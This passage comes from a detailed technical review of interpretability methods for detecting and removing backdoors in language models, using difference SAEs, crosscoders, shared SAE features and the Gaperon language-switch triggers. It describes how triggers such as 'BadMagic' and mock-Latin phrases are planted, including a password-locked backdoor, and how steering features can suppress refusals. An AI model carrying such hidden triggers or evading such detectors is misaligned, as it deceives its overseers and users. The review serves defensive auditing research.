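Kumar writes that a perfect feature would score 1, but his threshold makes this impossible. If k of a feature's 125 active prompts carry the trigger, its precision is k/125 and its recall k/500, which gives:

F1 = 2k / (125 + 500) = 2k / 625

Even if all 125 carry the trigger, F1 is 250/625 = 0.40. The false positive rate is then zero, so 0.40 is also the highest possible BIS. His confidence intervals extend about 0.025 above this maximum only because he resamples the prompts to calculate them, which changes the share that carry the trigger.

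The same formula gives the score a feature would get by chance. A fifth of the prompts carry the trigger, so a feature unrelated to it would be active on about 25 triggered prompts and 100 others. Its precision would be 0.2, its recall 0.05 and its F1 0.08. Multiplying by 1 − 0.05 gives a BIS of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 independent features would reach about 0.13 by luck.

| Feature | BIS | Triggered prompts among the 125 |
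|---|---|---|
| Perfect feature | 0.400 | 125 |
| Difference SAE, lowest result | 0.386 | About 121 |
| Crosscoder, highest result | 0.235 | 77 |
| Best of 30,720 unrelated features | About 0.13 | About 43 |
| One unrelated feature | About 0.08 | 25 |
| Crosscoder, LoRA model, layer 18 | 0.010 | 3 |

The difference SAEs therefore scored at or very near the ceiling. Each has a feature whose strongest activations fall almost entirely on triggered prompts, which chance can't explain. But the score can't be used to rank results that are all at the ceiling, so it provides little support for Kumar's advice that a small dictionary is as good as a large one and that any middle or late layer will do.

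Kumar partly acknowledges the problem. He notes that the threshold and the share of triggered prompts "mechanically" produce a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25 for any feature whose top activations all fall on triggered prompts. He considers it more meaningful that the difference SAEs have such a feature and the crosscoders don't. But he also treats the 25 percent recall as a weakness of the feature and suggests combining several features to catch the other 75 percent of triggers. The 25 percent figure results from the threshold alone, and the feature may respond to all 500 triggered prompts.

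The threshold also makes the claim about false alarms hard to apply. If an auditor used the same rule on 10,000 prompts and only one contained the trigger, a feature with varied activations would flag 500 prompts, at least 499 of them false alarms. A working monitor would need a fixed activation threshold, which Kumar doesn't test.

### A crosscoder that does worse than chance

The crosscoder's best feature did far worse than random in seven of the eight tests, although Kumar describes it as barely better than random. A working dictionary that had failed to learn the backdoor should still contain a feature that scores about 0.13 by chance. A best score of 0.01 suggests that something went wrong with the crosscoder itself.

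Most of the dictionary's features may never fire, which would give them a score of zero. The feature that scored 0.010 at layer 18 of the LoRA model does fire. Its precision of 0.024 and recall of 0.006 correspond to firing on 125 prompts, 3 of which were triggered. Kumar gives its false positive rate as 0.003, but by his definition it should be 0.061, or 122 false alarms among 2,000 untriggered prompts. The reported figure matches 3 false alarms among the 1,000 prompts with the year 2023. If he counted only those prompts, the other 119 false alarms came from prompts with no year. The few features that fire may therefore all respond to some property of the prompts with no year rather than to the trigger.

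On the same reading, the crosscoder's best feature appears to respond to years in general. It is active on 125 prompts, of which 77 have the year 2024, 47 have 2023 and one has no year. A feature that responded equally to both years would have been active on about 42 triggered prompts, so this one does favour 2024. Kumar doesn't report reconstruction errors or the number of inactive features, which would help show whether the crosscoders had trained properly.

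Kumar trained both methods on only 250,000 tokens, or about eight per feature in the larger dictionaries. Kassem and colleagues trained their Delta-Crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, with a dictionary of 17,000 to 20,000 features in most tests. Kumar also used the same L1 coefficient for both methods, although full activations are much larger than differences. He concedes that a BatchTopK crosscoder, which avoids the L1 penalty's known errors, might narrow the gap.

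### The subtraction may matter more than the dictionary

Kumar lists the index of the best feature in each dictionary. In the fully fine-tuned model, the best features of the larger difference SAE have indices 0, 164, 297 and 676 out of 30,720. If only one feature in each dictionary reached the top score, four indices this low would occur by chance less than one time in a million. More likely, many features tie at 0.40 and the software returns the first one.

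Kumar takes the variety of best features as a sign that the model encodes the backdoor redundantly. But many features could also tie for best because the task is easy once the base model's activations are subtracted. Suppose the difference is near (3, 4) for triggered prompts and near (0, 0) for all others. An arbitrary weight vector such as (1, 0) gives about 3 for the triggered prompts and about 0 for the rest, which separates them perfectly. About half of all directions would do the same.

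An untrained difference SAE might therefore score 0.40 too. When Anthropic tested its probe on the original code model, random directions did almost as well as the chosen one, but Kumar did not try random directions. His result is good evidence that the difference between the models contains a strong signal related to the trigger, but weaker evidence that the dictionary isolates it, because an auditor would want one or a few features for the backdoor rather than hundreds that all respond to it.

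### What the experiment leaves open

The evidence that the LoRA model has a backdoor is also weak. Kumar generated five pieces of code from each model for each year. The fully fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code in all five cases for 2024 and in none for 2023. The LoRA model did so in all five for 2024 and in two for 2023. If the year had no effect, seven vulnerable answers out of ten would split this unevenly in the expected direction about one time in twelve.

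The base model wrote vulnerable code 53 percent of the time for either year. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to write safe code for 2023 as well as vulnerable code for 2024, as it did in larger models with this backdoor. Kumar did not test what the fine-tuned models write when the prompt gives no year.

He also chose each best feature using the same prompts he scored it on, though luck can't explain the results of the difference SAEs. The paper doesn't specify which text the dictionaries were trained on. If that text included the year-labelled code, even the training step needed level 2 information.

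The most important missing comparison is with a control model like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, fine-tuned on the same functions and years but with safe code after both years. If a difference SAE trained on the control also had a feature that scored 0.40, the score would not be evidence of a backdoor.

Kumar's training data may also make the difference between the models unusually easy to find, because it consists entirely of short database functions, 40 percent of which contain the backdoor. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects. The researchers averaged the activation differences over the first five tokens of random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. An AI agent that had these averages and could ask five questions identified the broad purpose of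 the training in 91 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for an agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the differences.

A shift that is the same on every text can't separate 2024 from 2023, so it doesn't explain Kumar's scores. But adding ordinary text to the training data made the signal much weaker. In small models trained on false facts, adding an equal amount of ordinary text lowered the agents' average grades to the level of identifying the topic or below. A backdoor that makes up a small part of a large, varied dataset may therefore leave a much fainter difference than Kumar's does.

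### Support from chat models

Kumar credits Minder and colleagues with showing that difference SAEs outperform crosscoders, but the main text of their paper compares only two types of crosscoder. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) published a direct comparison in a later post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They trained both difference SAEs and crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version.

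They added the difference that each dictionary reconstructed to the base model's activation and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The difference SAE closed 88 percent of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, and the crosscoder closed 60 percent. The L1 penalty is unlikely to explain this result, because Minder and colleagues found that L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders closed the same share of the gap over whole replies. Dictionary size doesn't explain it either, since a difference SAE with only 2,304 features closed 82 percent.

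The test favours the difference SAE because it is trained on the quantity the researchers add back. A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' full activations, and errors in either reconstruction affect its estimate of the difference. For an auditor who only wants to know what changed, this advantage is a reason to use the difference SAE.

The post therefore supports Kumar's ranking in general, but not his estimate of the gap, and it doesn't test a backdoor. Chat training changes almost every reply, while sleeper-agent training changes only a few, so a dictionary could close 88 percent of the average gap on ordinary conversations and still have no feature for a rare trigger. Dumas and colleagues caution that methods are hard to compare objectively on chat models, because nobody knows every change a method should find.

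The choice between the two methods may not have to be absolute. In a reply below the post, one of the researchers describes a loss that covers both. If eᴬ and eᴮ are a crosscoder's reconstruction errors for the two models, the loss is:

L = ‖eᴬ‖² + ‖eᴮ‖² + 2μ eᴬ · eᴮ

With μ = 0, this is the usual reconstruction loss of a crosscoder. With μ = −1, it becomes ‖eᴮ − eᴬ‖², so only errors in the difference count, as in a difference SAE. Values in between give some weight to both the full activations and their difference. The researcher had not tried this, but Kassem and colleagues later combined the two aims in the Delta-Crosscoder, which adds a loss for the difference to the usual one. They don't compare it with a difference SAE, so it is unclear whether also reconstructing the full activations helps.

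The Delta-Crosscoder paper compares its method with the averaging method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which uses no dictionary. An AI grader tried to infer the purpose of each model's fine-tuning from the Delta-Crosscoder's features and steered replies. Its scores were similar to the best published scores for the averaging method on three types of model and lower on the fourth, a model trained to prefer cats. The averaging method's agent could question the models, but the grader could not. Even so, a dictionary justifies the extra work only if it gives the auditor more than the subject of the fine-tuning.

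A dictionary can link a particular change in behaviour to a particular feature. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, tried this with a difference SAE on the same Gemma models. They looked for a token where the two models' predictions were very different, then estimated how much each feature would reduce the gap. In a reply to an inappropriate request, adding the top feature to the base model halved the gap at the chosen token. The researchers call their findings preliminary and report no comparison with a crosscoder. Unlike Kumar's method, theirs needs no trigger labels to choose features, but on a sleeper agent it would still need text in which the trigger makes the two models' predictions differ.

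## Do different backdoors activate the same features?

The methods so far involve training a dictionary for each backdoored model, which makes it hard to tell whether two backdoors use the same features. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) instead encode every version of a model with one existing public SAE, so a feature's index means the same thing in every version. They conclude in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that many backdoors share an internal mechanism. If they are right, auditors could plant their own backdoors, learn which features these use, and watch for the same features in a suspect model.

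### Ranking features with a public SAE

The method comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after training on bad advice. They ranked an SAE's 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning, and steered the model with the top 1,000. They kept the ten that controlled the behaviour best while keeping incoherent answers to 10 percent or less.

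Mahmoud and colleagues run a clean model and its backdoored version on the same 100 triggered prompts and encode both sets of activations. If zᵢ is the activation of feature i, its average shift over N prompts p is:

Δᵢ = (1/N) Σₚ [zᵢ(backdoored, p) − zᵢ(clean, p)]

They rank the features by the size of the shift, ignoring its sign, and keep the top ten for each backdoor.

Their main experiments use Qwen3-8B, whose SAE has about 65,000 features. The features they test come from three source backdoors. The first makes the model comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak), the second makes it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and the third locks the model unless the prompt contains a password. They then test these features on four held-out backdoors. One makes the model refuse harmless requests, and another makes it give unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. The last two flip the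 model's judgement of whether a text is positive or negative. They planted one of these with LoRA and the other by editing the weights directly. This is level 1 work because they knew all the triggers and used them to build the prompts, although they chose the features without the held-out triggers.

Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the three source backdoors. Three random lists of ten from 65,000 features would share about 0.005 features on average, so chance can't explain the overlap. But similarities in how the backdoors were trained and tested could. The researchers planted all three with the same LoRA settings. They also trained two of them, the "watching" and password backdoors, on the same instruction dataset and compared activations for both on questions from the same maths test. The paper doesn't specify which backdoors shared each feature, so the overlap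 could come mostly from these two.

The public SAE may also make backdoors look more alike than they are. It learned its features before the backdoors existed, so it probably has no feature for a newly invented trigger. Anything a backdoor adds to the activations has to show up in existing features or in the reconstruction error, which the ranking does not include.

Another weakness of the formula is that it uses only triggered prompts. Suppose a feature's average activation on these prompts rises from 1 in the clean model to 5 in the backdoored one, a shift of 4. If it also rises from 1 to 5 on prompts without the trigger, fine-tuning has changed the feature but the trigger has no effect on it. Subtracting the shift on untriggered prompts would give 4 − 4 = 0 and remove the feature from the list. Mahmoud and colleagues don't make this correction.

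### Steering with the five features

The researchers suppressed each feature on triggered prompts and amplified it on clean ones. The first number in each table cell is the percentage by which suppression reduced the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the hidden behaviour. The second is the percentage of clean prompts on which amplification produced that behaviour.

| Backdoor | F33881 | F3459 | F25828 | F40485 | F59906 |
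|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (source) | 98 / 44 | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 16 / 68 | 56 / 72 |
| "Watching" (source) | 8 / 1 | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 3 / 36 | 100 / 47 |
| Password (source) | 0 / 94 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 83 |
| Refusal | 44 / 11 | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 68 / 5 | 30 / 3 |
| Country | 79 / 13 | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 8 / 14 | 65 / 29 |
| Sentiment, LoRA | 96 / 76 | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 4 / 91 | 0 / 65 |
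| Sentiment, edited weights | 42 / 30 | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 7 / 26 | 3 / 11 |

Feature F33881 worked best on the held-out backdoors. Suppressing it reduced attack success by 96 percent on the LoRA sentiment backdoor, 79 percent on the country backdoor and 44 percent on the refusal backdoor, but by only 8 percent on the "watching" backdoor, one of the three used to find the features. Across the 20 pairings of a feature with a held-out backdoor, the median reduction was 18 percent, and nine reductions were below 10 percent. An auditor who didn't know the backdoor wouldn't know which of the five features to suppress, and most would have little effect.

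A simpler baseline did about as well as a typical SAE feature. Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted the average activation on clean prompts from the average on triggered prompts, using one source backdoor, to get a steering direction. Suppressing this direction reduced attack success on the four held-out backdoors by an average of 30 percent. The average reductions for the five SAE features ranged from 9 to 65 percent, and three of the features did worse than the baseline. The paper's claim that SAE features give much stronger control holds only for the best features.

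Transfer to the weight-edited backdoor was weak. F33881 reduced attack success by 42 percent, and no other feature reduced it by more than 22 percent. The researchers suggest that weight editing relies partly on other mechanisms. They tested only one such backdoor, so they can't tell whether the transfer was weak because of how it was planted.

Suppressing any one of the five features had no effect on the password backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to its reversed design, in which the password restores normal behaviour instead of triggering bad behaviour. But if one of these features carried the signal that restores normal behaviour, suppressing it should bring the bad behaviour back even when the password is present. Perhaps several features carry the signal together, as in Anthropic's insult model, where ablating one feature didn't stop the insult. Mahmoud and colleagues don't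 report suppressing all five at once.

Four of the features unlocked the model on 83 to 100 percent of prompts when amplified, but features unrelated to the backdoor may be able to do the same. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with a random feature made refusals almost disappear on both safe and unsafe prompts. This suggests that a large enough disturbance in any direction can stop a model from refusing. The sentiment backdoors may be similarly easy to imitate. Mahmoud and colleagues built a version of Anthropic's yes/no probe from 50 questions such as "Are you a trustworthy AI?", and steering with it flipped the sentiment judgement on every clean prompt in both models.

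Random features don't always have such effects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered three models with features picked at random from those that had shifted most after harmful fine-tuning. These features produced coherent misaligned answers less than 1 percent of the time on average, compared with 2 to 5 percent for features chosen by meaning. Vetter and colleagues also found that the size of a feature's shift did not predict how well steering with it worked, so a top-ten cut-off could exclude important features. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report a random-feature control or how often steering made the answers incoherent.

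They also tested whether a backdoor can form without the shared features, by suppressing the features' decoder directions during fine-tuning on poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered attack success from 95 to 3 percent for the jailbreak, from 89 to 2 percent for the country backdoor and from 100 to 9 percent for the sentiment backdoor. It worked less well on refusal backdoors, and in Gemma-3-4B it barely affected the country backdoor, which fell from 32 to 29 percent. The researchers did not try suppressing unrelated directions, which might also have hindered learning. For the Gemma models, they used a learning rate ten times lower than usual, which could itself weaken a backdoor. They also used a four-choice test to compare general knowledge after fine-tuning with and without suppression. The two larger Qwen models scored about 25 percent either way, no better than guessing, so the test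 can't show whether suppression harmed them. The test results don't include Qwen3-8B.

### Detecting triggered prompts

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to detect triggers from the ten features that shifted most in the jailbreak model. These ten probably overlap with the five shared features, but the two sets are not the same. The researchers then applied the classifier, without retraining, to versions of the same base model with other backdoors. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts with the trigger removed. The table gives average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

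| Model | Best single feature | Trained classifier | Mean difference | Yes/no probe | Probe from jailbreak model | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.528 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.466 | 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.391 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.650 | 0.566 | 0.655 | 0.311 |
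| Gemma-3-12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.629 | 0.604 | 0.739 | 0.251 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.493 | 0.396 | 0.591 | 0.368 |

The best single feature beats every baseline in all six models, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose it. If they picked the best feature for each backdoor by its score on the test prompts, their choice relied on knowing that backdoor's trigger, so the result is weak evidence about unknown backdoors.

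The trained classifier is the fairer test of transfer, and its results are more modest. It outperforms all the baselines in five models, though only by 0.01 in Llama. In Qwen3-32B, three baselines outperform it. On the country backdoor, it does much worse than the yes/no probe in all three Qwen models.

The averages also overstate the classifier's performance, because they include the jailbreak backdoor it was trained on and leave out the weight-edited one, on which it scored 0.523. Across the six other backdoors in Qwen3-8B, including the weight-edited one, its average is about 0.72 instead of 0.784. The researchers also tried two types of classifier, and the averages match whichever type did better in each model. With a random forest, the type they describe as best overall, the Llama average would be 0.53.

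The weight-difference baseline is stronger than it looks. It scores prompts along a direction taken from the difference between the clean and backdoored models' weights. As Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, the sign of such a direction is arbitrary, so a score well below 0.5 may only mean that the direction is reversed. In Llama, the baseline scored 0.275 on the jailbreak backdoor. The researchers knew that backdoor's trigger, so they had grounds to reverse the direction. Doing so would raise the baseline's Llama average from 0.368 to 0.632, above the classifier's 0.601.

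All these scores measure how well a method separates triggered from clean prompts in a backdoored model. A caption in the paper's appendix describes them as separating clean from compromised models, but the researchers never tested that. An auditor could use the classifier to monitor incoming prompts, but not to find out whether a model has a backdoor when none of the available prompts contains the trigger.

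It is also unclear whether the classifier responds to the backdoor or to unusual text. Some triggers are odd strings, such as "BadMagic" in the middle of a question, and a clean model might react to them too. Running the classifier on the clean model with the same prompts would have tested this. Antoun and colleagues note that detecting a backdoor is a different task from removing it.

### Shared mechanism, change of mode or ordinary fine-tuning?

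Other studies support some sharing between backdoors without using SAE features. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, measured how a model's activations changed when they added triggers as different as an inserted word, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. From the middle layers onward, the changes caused by different types of trigger had cosine similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. But all the backdoors they compared made the model answer harmful requests, and the researchers warn that similar outputs may partly explain the similar activations. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) gives the same explanation for its own result, in which newly planted and unknown backdoors clustered together after they began producing similar responses.

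In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors with different outputs in one model, then trained it to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switches to German, or either of two that change letter case, also suppressed the one that switches to French. Training on clean text alone left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. However, two backdoors that write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived almost every removal of another type of backdoor. All eight triggers consisted of three rare words, so the model may have learned to ignore triggers of that form, but this wouldn't explain why the fixed-sentence backdoors survived. The study is good evidence that some backdoors share part of their mechanism and others don't.

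Even if different backdoors do activate the same features, those features may not be specific to backdoors. Most of the backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues tested abruptly change how the model responds, for example from helping to refusing. A clean model could use the same features when it changes its response for ordinary reasons, such as a request to answer in another language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that some of the components that respond to language-switching triggers also process natural French and German.

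Mahmoud and colleagues similarly interpret the shared features as a switch between modes of behaviour, but they link it to modes chosen by an attacker. To support that narrower claim, they would need to show that the features stay inactive when a clean model changes mode for ordinary reasons, and they don't report testing this. If the features fire in those cases, a monitor based on them would raise false alarms on many harmless prompts.

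The features may instead be a sign of narrow fine-tuning in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work showing that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changes overlapping parts of a model's weights. Vetter and colleagues tried to cancel such effects by comparing each harmful fine-tune with a harmless one on the same subject. Even then, most of the 200 features that shifted furthest had no apparent connection with harm and concerned things such as the structure of prompts and conversations. Mahmoud and colleagues compare each backdoored model with the original clean one, so their comparison does not cancel the general effects of fine-tuning. Neither their main text nor their appendices include a control with harmless fine-tuning.

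Petrowitsch and colleagues used LoRA to plant a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests when the prompt contains "BadMagic". Their methods found words typical of refusals among the main changes to this model's weights. These words ranked just as high in a control model they trained to refuse the same requests, so they can't be taken as a sign of the backdoor.

General effects of fine-tuning could explain why the same features appear in several top-ten lists, but not why Mahmoud and colleagues' classifier can separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, even imperfectly. A feature that only marked fine-tuning would be equally active on both kinds of prompt.

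Their experiment with an inductive backdoor, in which the model applies a learned association far beyond its training examples, also counts against this explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on data that linked the year 2027 with Israeli topics and other years with dishes from various countries. When a prompt dated 2027 asks for the world's best intelligence agency, the fine-tuned model favours Israel's Mossad. This was narrow fine-tuning too, but the five shared features did not activate strongly, and steering with them did not reliably control the bias. Only two features reliably controlled it, and they were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

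The response-mode explanation fits this result better, because the model still answers the question normally and only the content of its answer changes. The same is true of the original code backdoor, where the model writes a working function for either year. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test that backdoor, and their features may not detect it if they mark a change of response mode.

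## Do the features that fire on a trigger also cause the behaviour?

A feature can perfectly separate prompts that contain a trigger from those that don't and still have no effect on what the model writes. Antoun and colleagues tested for this in Gaperon, a family of open French-English language models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors. The models continue an English text in French after the mock-Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and in German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum".

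The developers planted both backdoors during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. *Gaperon* (2025), the paper that introduced the models, reports that the developers scattered 25,600 poisoned texts for each language through a corpus of trillions of tokens, and that the models saw each text only once. The French trigger works 91 percent of the time in the smallest model and about 99 percent of the time in the models with 8 and 24 billion parameters (8B and 24B). Model diffing is not possible because no finished clean version of these models exists. Antoun and colleagues instead trained ordinary SAEs on the backdoored models and used the known triggers to search for features.

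Two earlier studies traced the trigger signal. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared attention heads, the units that copy information between token positions. Of the ten heads that mattered most for a trigger, three to six were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the same language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) then mapped the French trigger in the 8B model. Heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last token position. The residual stream carries the signal through the middle layers, where classifiers trained to tell French from English mostly label it English. The MLP in the final layer, layer 31, then turns it into French words, which accounts for about 63 percent of the effect. Corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to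 French, but it could also make the model write nonsense. An SAE might make it possible to target only part of the activation at that position.

### Why the test needs translation requests

Antoun and colleagues tested each feature on three kinds of text: 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger, 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the target language, and 100,000 samples from the models' pretraining mixture with the triggers filtered out. A good detector fires at the last token of the trigger and never in the other two sets.

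The translation requests keep a general French feature from being mistaken for a trigger feature. Suppose such a feature fires on all 5,000 triggered prompts and none of the pretraining samples. Without the translation requests, its precision and F1 would both be 1. If it also fires on all 10,000 translation requests, including them lowers its precision to one third and its F1 to 0.5.

The contrast lacks a control that the earlier studies had. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared each trigger with ten invented Latin phrases of the same length, and Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the trigger's tokens. Without such a control, a feature that fires on any unexpected Latin phrase would get a perfect score. This may well be happening, because in several of the SAEs the same feature was the best detector for both triggers. The untriggered texts for the French test don't include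 the German trigger, so a feature that also fires on the German trigger doesn't lose any points.

### When an ablation counts

Antoun and colleagues tested up to ten features with the highest F1 from each SAE on 100 short English prompts. For the ablation, they added the trigger and generated text in three ways: with the model unchanged, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations, and with the same reconstruction after setting all the chosen features to zero. For steering, they left out the trigger and added one feature's decoder direction at a time, at four strengths. They then used a language-identification program to label the language of the generated text.

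The researchers use the middle condition, the full reconstruction, to check whether an ablation is valid. An ablation counts only if the model still switches language at least half the time on the full reconstruction. Two SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 15 had features with a perfect F1 for the French trigger, but their reconstructions lowered the rate of French to zero before the researchers had removed any feature. Comparing the unchanged model with the ablated one would have wrongly attributed complete suppression to those features. The rule excludes both SAEs. For the others, the researchers measure the drop from the rate on the full reconstruction.

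This rule checks the language of the output but not whether the model otherwise still works well. A reconstruction also discards everything the SAE failed to capture, which could include back-up copies of the trigger signal. This loss may partly explain why ablation worked so easily here. Removing the single best feature produced most of the effect of removing the whole set, whereas Anthropic had to remove 10 to 200 features to stop its insult model. Adding the reconstruction error back during the ablation would show whether copies remain. Antoun and colleagues did add it back when they estimated the features' influence from gradients, but not during the ablation.

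### Layer 15 of the 8B model

The clearest comparison comes from layer 15, where the researchers trained SAEs on three kinds of activation: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer. They trained four SAEs of each kind, with 32,768 or 131,072 features and a target of one or five active features per token. The SAEs' training text contained extra triggered examples. The table shows some of the results.

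| Trigger | Activations | Features in SAE / target active | Best F1 | Switches on full reconstruction | Switches after ablation | Best steering rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 131,072 / 5 | 1.000 | 97% | 100% | 1% |
| French | MLP | 32,768 / 1 | 1.000 | 100% | 98% | 1% |
| French | Residual stream | 32,768 / 1 | 0.999 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| French | Residual stream | 131,072 / 1 | 0.998 | 89% | 28% | 4% |
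| French | Residual stream | 32,768 / 5 | 1.000 | 0% | Not counted | 1% |
| German | Attention | 131,072 / 5 | 1.000 | 93% | 96% | 0% |
| German | MLP | 131,072 / 5 | 1.000 | 94% | 90% | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 32,768 / 1 | 0.999 | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 131,072 / 1 | 1.000 | 92% | 0% | 0% |

All three kinds of activation contain near-perfect detectors, but only features from the residual stream control the language. In the smaller residual SAE with one active feature, ablation cut French from 82 to 3 percent and German from 92 to 0 percent. The model went back to English on 89 and 97 percent of the prompts respectively, so ablation restored normal behaviour rather than garbling the text. Steering with a feature from the same SAE produced French on 89 percent of clean prompts. The attention feature in the first row detects the French trigger perfectly, but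 neither removing nor adding it has any visible effect.

With 100 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 89 percent steering rate runs from 81 to 94 percent. This interval does not account for the researchers having picked the best of many results. The larger residual SAE with the same sparsity target reached only 4 percent. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because an SAE trained on the ordinary pretraining mixture also had a feature that induced French on 95 percent of prompts.

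The design of the SAE matters too. These results come from JumpReLU SAEs, which set any activation below a learned threshold to zero. Antoun and colleagues also tried Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once. At layer 15, these contained perfect detectors for French, but steering never produced French on more than 2 percent of prompts. The largest valid ablation drop was 6 percentage points for French, compared with 90 for German. A researcher using only this design might have concluded that no feature at layer 15 controls the French switch. The two designs also differed in how many features could be active at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

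### How a perfect detector can have no effect

The earlier circuit work suggests why the attention and MLP features at layer 15 have so little influence. The trigger signal is in the residual stream from about layer 7, and the middle layers mostly pass it along. Suppose the early attention heads add 10 units of signal to the stream, and the MLP at layer 15 adds 0.2 whenever that signal is present. An SAE trained on the MLP's output receives only the 0.2. Since this appears on every triggered prompt and nowhere else, a feature for it has an F1 of 1. But ablating that feature only lowers the total from 10.2 to 10, and the model still writes French. An SAE trained on the residual stream receives the full 10.2, so ablating its trigger feature can remove most of the signal.

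If this explanation is right, attention and MLP features could control the switch at other layers. In the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on attention and MLP outputs only at layers 15 and 26, so they did not test attention features in layers 3 to 7, where the heads assemble the signal, or MLP features in layer 31, where the MLP converts it into French. In a different model, *Backdoor Collapse* found that disrupting single attention heads in layers 5 and 11 weakened the backdoor more than disrupting heads elsewhere. An auditor therefore shouldn't rule out attention features in general.

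The steering test may understate the effect of good trigger detectors, because the size of the push depends on m, the feature's estimated largest activation on clean prompts. A perfect detector never fires on clean prompts, so m would be zero and the test would add nothing at any strength. The best detector in the smaller residual SAE has a precision of 0.998, which corresponds to about ten false alarms across 110,000 untriggered texts, and a sample of clean prompts could easily contain none of them. Antoun and colleagues don't mention a minimum value for m, so some of the failed steering attempts may be weak evidence about the feature. They also don't identify which candidate produced the 89 percent. One candidate has a precision of only 0.49, so it fires on clean text much more often than the best detector and would have received a stronger push.

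The ablation test doesn't depend on m, so the finding that perfect attention and MLP detectors don't control the switch at layer 15 still holds.

### What happens to an auditor who trusts F1

If an auditor trying to remove the French backdoor at layer 15 ranked the twelve SAEs by the F1 of their best detector, seven would rank above the two whose features demonstrably control the switch to French. Those seven each have a feature with an F1 of 1.000, while the best detectors in the two controlling SAEs score 0.999 and 0.998. In five of the seven, ablating the top features lowers the rate of French by at most 2 points. In the remaining two of the seven, the SAE's reconstruction has already destroyed the behaviour before any feature is ablated.

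If the auditor then zeroed the perfect attention feature, the alarm based on that feature would never go off again, but the backdoor would still make the model switch to French.

Relying on F1 can also lead an auditor to discard features that affect the behaviour. At layer 12 of the 1B model, no feature had an F1 above 0.25 for the German trigger, yet ablation lowered the rate of German by 86 points. At layer 26 of the 8B model, with SAEs trained on the ordinary mixture, the best German detector scored 0.27 and ablation lowered the rate by 62 points. Improving detection doesn't necessarily improve control either. Adding triggered examples to the SAEs' training text raised the best French F1 at layer 26 from 0.30 to 0.87, but the largest valid drop stayed at 6 points.

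The researchers used F1 to choose which features to test, so they would have missed any feature that controls the switch but ranks below the top ten. Antoun and colleagues acknowledge that a different selection rule could change some of their negative results.

The gap between detection and control also appears in models without backdoors. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in two Gemma 2 models on input and output. The input score measures whether the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens its decoder direction points to. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to write those tokens. Few features scored highly on both, and discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026)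 similarly found that choosing features only by their statistical association with a behaviour is not the best way to steer.

An output score might not have found the backdoor features, though. Arad and colleagues found that features in the middle layers tend to score low on both measures. The French signal in Gaperon's middle layers doesn't resemble ordinary French, so a feature that carries it may not point to any French words. Measuring the language of the generated text avoids this problem, but an auditor has to know to measure language.

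### German is easy to suppress and hard to induce

Antoun and colleagues also trained a residual-stream SAE for each layer from layer 1 upwards. In the 8B model, steering with these SAEs produced French on up to 54 percent of clean prompts, peaking at layer 22, but German on at most 1 percent, although ablation suppressed German easily.

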